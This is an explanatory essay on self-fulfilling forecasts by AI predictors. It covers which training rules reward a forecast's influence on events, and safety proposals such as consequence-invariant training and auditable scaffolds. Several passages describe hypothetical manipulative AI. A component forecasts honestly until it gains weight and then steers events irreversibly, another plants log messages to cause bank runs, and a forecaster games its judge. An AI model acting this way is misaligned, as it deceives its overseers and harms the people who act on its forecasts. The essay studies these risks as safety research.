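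Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, challenged the premise about self-knowledge. He argued that if the data contain enough information about the forecaster, the network has to model the forecaster. It would then hold the same information twice, once in its prediction process and once in its model of the world. Training tends to favour simple models, so he expected the network to use one copy for both purposes. Maxwell replied that the prediction code isn't part of the data being compressed, just as a file-compression program has no special ability to compress its own source code. Hubinger answered that a modern network learns its prediction process, so both copies are in the parameters.

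Hubinger seems right about where the information is, but reusing it may be difficult. To use its prediction process as a model of itself, a network would have to run that process again while making a forecast. A network that computes its answer in one pass through a fixed series of layers can't do this in full, although a language model that writes out its reasoning can come closer. Recognising its own forecasts also wouldn't, by itself, lead a network to choose one self-consistent forecast over another.

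Lukas Finnveden objected that the result depends on the data. If the machine trains on outcomes that follow its own predictions, he argued, training will select for models that find self-consistent forecasts. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if developers trained the machine on events it couldn't affect and then stopped updating it. Maxwell thought Finnveden was describing something closer to reinforcement learning, because an ordinary gradient doesn't simulate the future. The average update, proportional to (f(p) − p)∇p, supports part of each position. It pulls the forecast towards self-consistency without simulating the future, but it has no term that favors one self-consistent forecast over another.

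Another commenter pointed out that a machine could choose among self-fulfilling predictions because of a belief about itself. For example, the network might believe that the newspaper always prints the highest forecast that would come true. Asked about the bank, it expects the newspaper to print 0.9 and depositors to react accordingly, so it forecasts 0.9. The newspaper prints that forecast, and the chance of a run is 90%. The outcome supports the belief, but if the network had believed that the newspaper always prints the lowest such forecast, the outcome would have supported that belief too. In the commenter's version, the machine believes that it makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips, so it behaves as if it wanted paperclips, although it is only trying to predict correctly.

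In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepts that a dualist machine could reach self-consistent forecasts in several ways. Its model of the world might include a forecaster, not necessarily itself, whose predictions always come true. If the machine makes predictions by revising a story about the future until the story is plausible, it will keep adjusting that forecaster's prediction and the public's reaction until they match. In the comments, Maxwell conceded that this process could stall, because fixing one part of the story may spoil the other. Repeated use is a simpler route. If the operators keep asking the same question, and the machine learns each time what it last answered, its answers may settle on a self-consistent one.

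Human behaviour can produce data that encourage belief in such a forecaster. In Newcomb's problem, a player chooses one box or two after a predictor has guessed the choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people faced this choice repeatedly and saw an AI's predictions. The AI followed a fixed policy and did not learn. When it always predicted that people would take both boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because people adapted to it. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the AI was getting better at prediction, and a network trained on that record could make the same mistake.

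### Credit for parts of a model

So far the network has acted as a single forecaster, but its parts may disagree. A simple model is a forecaster that averages two components, one that always forecasts 0.9 and another that always forecasts 0.1. With equal weights, it announces 0.5. Suppose the public is fully suggestible, so the event's probability always equals the announced forecast.

If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each component's weight by the probability it gave to the event, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the next announcement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first event had a 50% chance of happening, so both components were wrong by 40 percentage points. But the next event has an 82% chance of happening, and if it does, the same component gains weight again. In the long run one component ends up with nearly all the weight,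 and its forecasts are then accurate because people act on them. Each component's chance of becoming the dominant one equals its current weight, so the first outcome raises one component's chance from 50% to 90%.

This is another case of chance selection, and the weights show no average reward for influence. If a component has weight w and forecasts a, and the forecaster announces p, the expected change in the component's weight is

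w(a − p)(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The component gains on average only if its forecast and the event's true probability are on the same side of the announcement. When f(p) = p, the expected change is zero. The expected change doesn't depend on the slope of f, so a component receives no extra credit for moving the announcement and thereby the event's probability.

Demski describes a more troubling case by comparing Bayesian learning to evolution. A gene that makes its carriers poison the air can spread even though it harms the whole species, as long as the poison harms carriers slightly less. Similarly, under Bayes' rule a component gains weight by predicting better than the others. It can therefore gain a lot by causing events that only it predicts, but nothing by making events easier for every component to predict. In Demski's example, components can influence events by writing messages in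 a diagnostic log that people read and act on.

Suppose a component with 1% of the weight writes a message in the log that starts a rumour and makes a bank run 90% likely. It forecasts 0.9, while the others forecast 0.1. The forecaster announces about 0.11 and has an expected loss of 0.36, whereas announcing 0.9 would give 0.045. If the component repeats this and three runs follow, its weight rises from 1% to 8%, 45% and then 88%. The influence here comes through the log rather than the forecast. Demski thinks forecasts alone could have similar effects, though less clearly.

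He also gives a reason to doubt that such manipulation would last. A component that forecasts 0.9 without writing anything gets the same credit as the one that writes the message. If writing the message reduces accuracy at all, the component that only forecasts gains weight faster, and eventually the manipulator has too little weight to affect events. The manipulator keeps its advantage only if other components can't learn when it is about to act.

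Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Maxwell's post, suggested that some components might be agents with goals of their own. Such a component could forecast accurately until it had enough weight, then make a forecast chosen for its irreversible effects. If that forecast was self-fulfilling, the learner would give the component even more weight. The learner could not detect such a component from past outcomes, because its earlier forecasts would match those of an honest one.

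Kosoy's argument requires a suitable agent to be among the components from the start. That is a reasonable assumption for an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every possible program. Gradient descent instead keeps one set of parameters and changes it gradually. Some researchers think that a large network works like a collection of competing subnetworks, which would make it more similar to the Bayesian learner. Even then, training would change the subnetworks as well as how much weight each one gets, so the Bayesian calculation can't be applied directly.

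### Four routes to using influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a forecaster could come to use its influence even though training computes no gradient through its effect on outcomes. Holding the outcomes fixed during updates does not fully block any of them.

| Route | What fixed outcomes do |
|---|---|
| The model searches over forecasts and picks one by its expected score | Further retraining corrects inaccurate choices, but not choices among accurate forecasts |
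| Other pressures select among models, such as population-based training or economic competition | Nothing, because the selection happens outside the updates |
| A model trained only on historical data is used where it has influence | Nothing, unless developers later retrain it on events it influenced |
| Developers use a method other than gradient updates | It depends on the method; Bayesian weighting, for example, gives no direct credit for influence |

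An example from Hudson shows what retraining can correct in a model that searches for the forecast with the best score. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The model would predict exactly 70% for these patients, so they would get no extra care and 90% of them would die. When the loss is half the squared error, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.065, compared with at least 0.205 for any forecast above 70%.

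Under supervised retraining with a learning rate of 0.1, the average update raises the forecast from 70% to 72%, so the next patients receive extra care. More of them survive, and the forecast falls again. With small steps, it hovers around the threshold, about 29% of these patients receive extra care, and 70% die. That is far worse than treating everyone, but better than the result of the search. The correction happens only if the developers keep training on these patients' outcomes.

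Historical data can leave a different problem unnoticed. Suppose a network has trained only on events that its forecasts couldn't affect, and it then forecasts an event with the reaction function f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p. It might have learned any of three rules:

- *Report the probability that the event would have without a forecast.* The network announces 0.28.
- *Report a forecast that will be accurate once announced.* It announces 0.40.
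- *Report the forecast with the lowest expected loss.* It announces 0.325.

All three rules give the same answer when forecasts have no effect, so the historical outcomes support them equally. An earlier version of Hudson's paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), describes this risk for a model that knows it can influence the outcome. Training only on unaffected events prevents a feedback loop but also excludes the outcomes that would have corrected 0.28 or 0.325 towards 0.40.

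In discussing learned search, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers the objection that training might accidentally produce an internal optimiser with its own goals. Training might pass through dangerous, less accurate predictors even if it would eventually lead to an honest one. The proposed design also has a separate part of the system choose among self-consistent forecasts, and that part must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

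### What is known about language models

No published experiment seems to have tested which self-consistent forecast a language model gives when its own answer would affect the event. Researchers could give a model the curve with self-consistent forecasts at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.55, and tell it that people will see its answer. A model that revised a high first guess would answer 0.55, one that chose the most predictable accurate forecast would answer 0.05, and one that maximised its score would answer 0. Since a model might also answer 0.05 because it prefers low numbers, the researchers would need to ask for the probability that the event doesn't happen as well. A model that favoured predictable events would then answer 0.95, while one that preferred low numbers would answer 0.45.

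The closest evidence concerns whether models have any specific knowledge about themselves. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked models whether they, the user or the system had written the preceding message. A model passed if it claimed its own messages at least ten percentage points more often than it claimed either the user's or the system's. Seven of 25 models passed.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined how well models predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. When the models had details of the test items, the combined answers of other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did. Asking about "you" instead of AI assistants in general changed the level and format of the answers, but didn't make them track the model's behaviour more closely.

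These results support Maxwell's premise that a network does not gain self-knowledge automatically. They are much weaker evidence that a language model would ignore its influence. To forecast accurately in the towns where the newspaper circulates, a model needs to know that someone will print the forecast and how readers usually respond. It can infer both from general knowledge about AI forecasts, without knowing anything that distinguishes it from other models.

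## Which training rules keep the term out, and which let it back in?

Most of the calculations so far assume plain regression on stored outcomes, but developers who train language models to forecast often use other rules. Whether those rules reward a prediction's influence depends on whether the training signal compares the scores of different forecasts after the world has reacted to each. In the bank example, such a comparison would favour printing 1, which has an average loss of 0.027, over printing 0.3, which has an average loss of 0.094.

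The question applies to the whole pipeline, including steps outside the updates, and a simulated reaction counts as much as a real one.

### Five rules

Regression on stored outcomes makes no such comparison. Each update has slope p − y, which depends on one forecast and one outcome.

In *score-function training*, the program draws its forecast at random from a distribution π that its parameters control. The newspaper prints the forecast p, the event resolves, and the developers move the parameters in the direction

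score × ∇log π(p),

which makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. On average this follows the slope of the expected score with the public's reaction counted, so it includes the influence term. If the program prints 0.3 in half of the months and 1 in the other half, training shifts it towards printing 1. Nobody needs to know anything about depositors, because the program tries different forecasts and receives a score for each.

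Fine-tuning only on forecasts that came true has a similar effect. Suppose the program announces either that a run is certain or that there will be no run. The first announcement comes true 94.6% of the time and the second 91.9%. If the developers discard the failed forecasts and train the program to imitate the rest, each round multiplies the odds of announcing a run by 0.946/0.919, or about 1.03. A program that starts at even odds announces a run about 95% of the time after 100 rounds.

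*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a similar method used in 2024, when researchers fine-tuned models on reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than a prediction market's. Such a filter rewards influence only if people acted on the forecasts before the events resolved. Keeping only correct yes-or-no answers also damages accuracy on events that nobody influences. If an event has a 30% chance, each round of training multiplies the odds of answering "no" by 0.7/0.3, and the program soon answers only "no". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the equivalent reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, leads to overconfidence.

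Developers could also fit an estimate f̂(p) of the reaction function to past forecasts and outcomes, then adjust the program to minimise the loss that f̂ predicts. Fitting the estimate is ordinary regression and rewards no influence. Differentiating through it does, because the slope is

(p − f̂(p)) + f̂′(p)(1/2 − p),

the full gradient with the estimate in place of the true function. In the linear example at 0.4, a correct estimate gives a slope of 0.03. A stop-gradient on f̂(p) brings the slope back to zero, and the program then uses its knowledge of readers only to be accurate.

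Choosing checkpoints, which are copies of the program saved during training, by their deployed accuracy lets the term's effect back in without changing any update. On the earlier curve, regression could produce one checkpoint at each of the stable forecasts, 0.05 and 0.55, both perfectly calibrated. If the developers publish each for a while and keep the one with the lower loss, they will keep 0.05, which has an expected loss of 0.024 against 0.124. A few dozen outcomes would normally be enough to show the difference. Small gains are much harder to detect. In the linear example, the difference between 0.4 and 0.325 would reach twice its typical error only after about 30,000 outcomes at each forecast. Selection by hand would therefore find large opportunities for influence and miss small ones. Population-based training, which Krueger and colleagues tested, automates this kind of selection.

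### Settled outcomes and shared outcomes

Score-function training contains no influence term if the forecast could not affect the outcome. The reaction function is then flat, and accuracy is the only thing a proper score can reward. *Narrow Decision Models* gives an identity that makes this concrete. A program answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. Its reward is 1 or 0 for being right or wrong, minus the probability it gave to the answer it drew. For a fixed outcome y, the average update is

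p(y − p)∇log p + (1 − p)(p − y)∇log(1 − p) = 2(y − p)∇p,

which is exactly twice the regression update. The label "reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't settle whether a forecaster receives credit for influence. One has to know whether the forecasts could have reached anyone who affected the events.

Even with live outcomes, it matters how training compares forecasts. Many current forecasters use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a score-function method that draws several forecasts for each question, scores them all against the one recorded outcome, and rewards each for scoring above the group's average. Suppose the program draws 0.3 and 1 for the same month, and the newspaper prints one of them.

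| Newspaper prints | Probability of a run | Expected loss of 0.3 | Expected loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.094 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.234 | 0.027 |

If the newspaper chooses at random, a forecast of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.164 and a forecast of 1 has 0.202, so the comparison within groups favours 0.3. A comparison between months, with each forecast scored only when it is printed, would favour 1.

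Subtracting the group's average removes the reward for predictability, because a more predictable event lowers the unavoidable part of every forecast's loss equally. The printed forecast can still gain by pulling the event towards itself and away from the other forecasts in the group. If the reaction function is a straight line and training can only shift all the forecasts up or down together, this incentive averages out to zero. If the reaction function is curved, some of the incentive can remain when the forecasts in a group are far apart. No published analysis seems to cover this case, but the result follows from the definitions.

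GRPO in its original form also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this can change which forecast training favours. For an event with a 60% chance and a large group of forecasts clustered around 0.6, their formula puts the favoured forecast at about 0.69 under squared error, and this target rises further as the forecasts move towards it. Ye and colleagues therefore drop the division.

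*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* treats forecasts near 0 or 1 as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early. Such forecasts therefore don't prove that a model has learned to steer events.

### How developers trained forecasters in 2025 and 2026

In most of the published work, the event was over before the model forecast it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward was −(p − y)². Accounts of its training data differ. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, while *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. *FutureWorld* also reports that Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter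 model on about 10,000 historical questions, and it describes both models as trained on static collections of already resolved questions.

Ye and colleagues replay history in more detail. They have their model forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events from several past dates, let it search only articles available by each date, and score each forecast. Nobody could have reacted to these forecasts at the time. Their proof about GRPO also excludes such reactions by assuming that the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome given the model's input. They choose checkpoints using a separate set of resolved events, so that choice doesn't depend on reactions to the forecasts either.

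Han and colleagues' setup is closer to the retraining loop, because its forecasts precede the outcomes. At eight each evening, their system collects up to 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a high of 84–85°F. A model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the model with GRPO. Han and colleagues ran this for eight consecutive days on three small models, and accuracy and calibration generally improved.

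They don't describe publishing the forecasts, so there are no readers whose reactions could affect the outcomes. If a newspaper printed one of the four forecasts, the calculation for shared outcomes would apply. The system also discards about 36% of questions because it can't find an outcome in time, either because the event was postponed or cancelled or because the source website is late in posting the result. These gaps could make the recorded events unrepresentative, though not because of anything the model forecast.

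In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) remove outcomes from training entirely. They argue that outcomes arrive slowly and can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck. In their tests, runs with detected errors reached the right answer about as often as runs without them. A second language model instead judges the forecaster's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, and gives the lowest reward for violations such as fabricated facts. On two of three benchmarks, their 35-billion-parameter model had the best Brier score of the systems they compared.

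If the reward doesn't depend on outcomes, a forecast can't earn reward by changing them. But the forecast can still influence the judge, and training favours whatever raises the judge's marks, whether or not it makes the forecast better. This training also does nothing to correct a published forecast towards the outcome's probability after publication.

None of these projects appears to have trained a model on events that its own published forecasts could have changed. The absence of learned steering in their results is therefore weak evidence that a widely read forecaster would not learn to steer events.

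### Consequence-invariance

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, whose central component is a predictor that learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset. They require its training to be *consequence-invariant*. Informally, this means that no part of training, including the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints, may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired.

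LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. He can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

The rule permits a predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to learn what would happen if the system announced a given probability, treating the announcement as an action rather than as evidence about the event. But no learning signal may pass back through the announced forecast, so training can't differentiate through a learned model of how the world reacts to it. The wider rule also excludes score-function training on live outcomes, filtering by what came true after publication, and choosing checkpoints by their accuracy in deployment.

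Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such an objective. One part fits beliefs about causes to past data, and another derives predictions about the future from those beliefs. A stop-gradient between the two parts prevents losses on those predictions from changing the beliefs. They have not yet established whether this satisfies the formal version of their rule.

The formal version is a symmetry under rearrangements of the possible futures that keep the past the same and put each future in the place of one that was equally likely beforehand. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when every question is translated to match the rearrangement. Training must make an update from predictor A to predictor B exactly as likely as the update from A's translated version to B's. A training process that favored one future over an equally likely one would break the symmetry,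 because exchanging the two futures would reverse which one it favored.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, limited to between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor secretly trying to move the marker to position 5 would forecast 75% at both −3 and 3, since both are left of 5. An invariant predictor can't do this, because exchanging left and right means its forecast at −3 must be 100% minus its forecast at 3.

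The same predictor could still steer the marker towards 0 by forecasting 75% at −3 and 25% at 3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and it matters for public forecasts because a preference for predictable events can be symmetric too. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the full gradient including the influence term is 0.1 − 0.2p. Swapping "run" and "no run" changes p to 1 − p and only reverses the gradient's sign, as it should for the opposite event. Checking this one symmetry would therefore miss a training rule that rewarded pushing the bank towards either extreme.

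Other symmetries might expose it, and the informal rule forbids it anyway. The informal rule is also easier to apply, since developers can inspect their own training code. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour and that how exactly it relates to the informal rule is still an open question.

### Do successive runs form the retraining loop?

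Under the rule, developers cannot add the outcomes of deployed forecasts to the current run's data. They can later include those outcomes as ordinary observations in a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. If people react to the published forecasts, successive runs form the retraining loop, even though no single run contains an influence term.

In the linear example, suppose the first run uses only events without public forecasts, 28% of which happened. The newspaper prints 0.28, and 36.4% of the next events happen. A second run that pooled equal numbers of events with and without public forecasts, without distinguishing them, would produce a forecast of 0.322. If every round added the same number of outcomes, the tenth run would produce about 0.374, and later runs would approach the self-consistent forecast of 0.40.

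Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish them, since it models each published forecast as an action with effects. After two different forecasts and enough outcomes, it could estimate the slope of 0.3 and calculate 0.40 directly. But as Heitzig notes, only the published forecast receives an outcome, so more runs would provide little information about forecasts unlike those the newspaper has printed. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. Whether a network could generalise from those cases to real depositors is an empirical question.

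The rule deals with some of the surviving pressures and leaves others alone.

| Pressure | Effect of consequence-invariance |
|---|---|
| Choosing models by their deployed results | Forbidden, including between runs |
| The pull towards self-consistent forecasts | Remains across runs |
| Chance leading to one self-consistent forecast rather than another | Remains across runs, though a large archive weakens it |
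| Forecasts that decide which outcomes get recorded | Remains; the accuracy argument assumes informative data |
| A learned search for high-scoring forecasts | Receives no direct reward, but could still arise by accident |

A business would find it hard to keep the ban on choosing between runs. If it withdrew a version because customers found its forecasts inaccurate, it would be selecting predictors by their deployed results.

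Bengio and colleagues argue that the probability of training accidentally producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a safety check on a mental-health chatbot to fail 100 times for each of 100 users. If each failure had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 failures would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative, and they have no measured values for C or R.

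A bank run can happen without any prediction error, because a perfectly honest predictor could supply the self-consistent forecast of 0.9. Preventing the run therefore depends on how the published forecast is chosen from the accurate ones.

### Choosing among accurate answers

In Scientist AI, the *scaffold*, which is the code around the predictor, looks for a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account. If there are several, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest remaining error. A *guardrail* also withholds forecasts that would raise the odds of harm too much. For example, if a bank had a 10% chance of a run without any forecast, publishing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds of a run from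 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase.

Heitzig would report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Because readers may narrow the answer down and act on part of it, he looks for the smallest set C that contains exactly the probabilities that would follow if readers acted on C or on any part of it. If the reaction to C only had to fall inside C, the condition would not single out an answer. In the startup example, {0.1}, {0.9} and the useless answer "between 0 and 1" would all qualify.

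The search for the smallest set starts with the probability that follows if the oracle gives no answer. Each step then adds the reactions to every set that one can form from the probabilities collected so far. Enlarging a set can only add reactions, so a smallest self-consistent set exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Under the simplifying conditions described earlier, the result is an interval between the no-forecast probability and a self-consistent forecast.

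The third approach is to ask the *counterfactual question* of how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig traces recent versions of this idea to work by Bengio and colleagues in 2024 and Fornasiere and colleagues in 2026.

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that each system has access to the reaction function and that the scaffold's designers count a bank run as the harm.

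| Approach | Linear example, 0.28 without a forecast | Bank, 0.5 without a forecast | Bank, 0.7 without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold that minimises predicted harm | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heitzig's interval | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Counterfactual question | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Heitzig objects that a system that chooses a single answer makes a decision about the world on grounds that the question did not supply. For the bank that starts at 0.7, the scaffold's answer of 0.1 would prevent a likely run, which is welcome but is still a policy decision. Bengio and colleagues reply that such decisions are acceptable if they are explicit and open to audit, rather than hidden in a network. This seems a good answer for bank runs, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is weaker for an election, where people disagree about which result would be harmful, and Bengio and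 colleagues accept that specifying harm is a very difficult normative question.

Heitzig's sets avoid that disagreement but may give readers too little information. A depositor who hears "between 10% and 50%" may not know whether to withdraw. The sets can also be awkward in form. In a version of the startup example where ambiguity itself unsettles the founder, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. Heitzig replies that the width reflects real indeterminacy, since the answer covers the whole scale only if every self-consistent set does. He also offers a more even-handed variant that includes every accurate single forecast, which gives 0.1 to 0.9 for the startup. Someone must still choose between the variants, but only once and before anyone asks a question. He suggests his rule as a criterion for the scaffold, but notes that the scaffold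 publishes one output and his rule produces a set.

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions on the grounds that their premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer. In the linear example, the newspaper would print 28%, but the event would happen 36.4% of the time. One reply is that readers sometimes want the counterfactual figure, as doctors do when deciding whether to treat a patient.

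Counterfactual questions also make it possible to keep the influence term out of training. Developers could delete some answers at random before anyone read them and train only on the outcomes of the events they predicted. Even score-function training would contain no influence term if it used only these unread answers. But the deleted answers would help nobody, and a forecaster of national elections would have very few outcomes to learn from.
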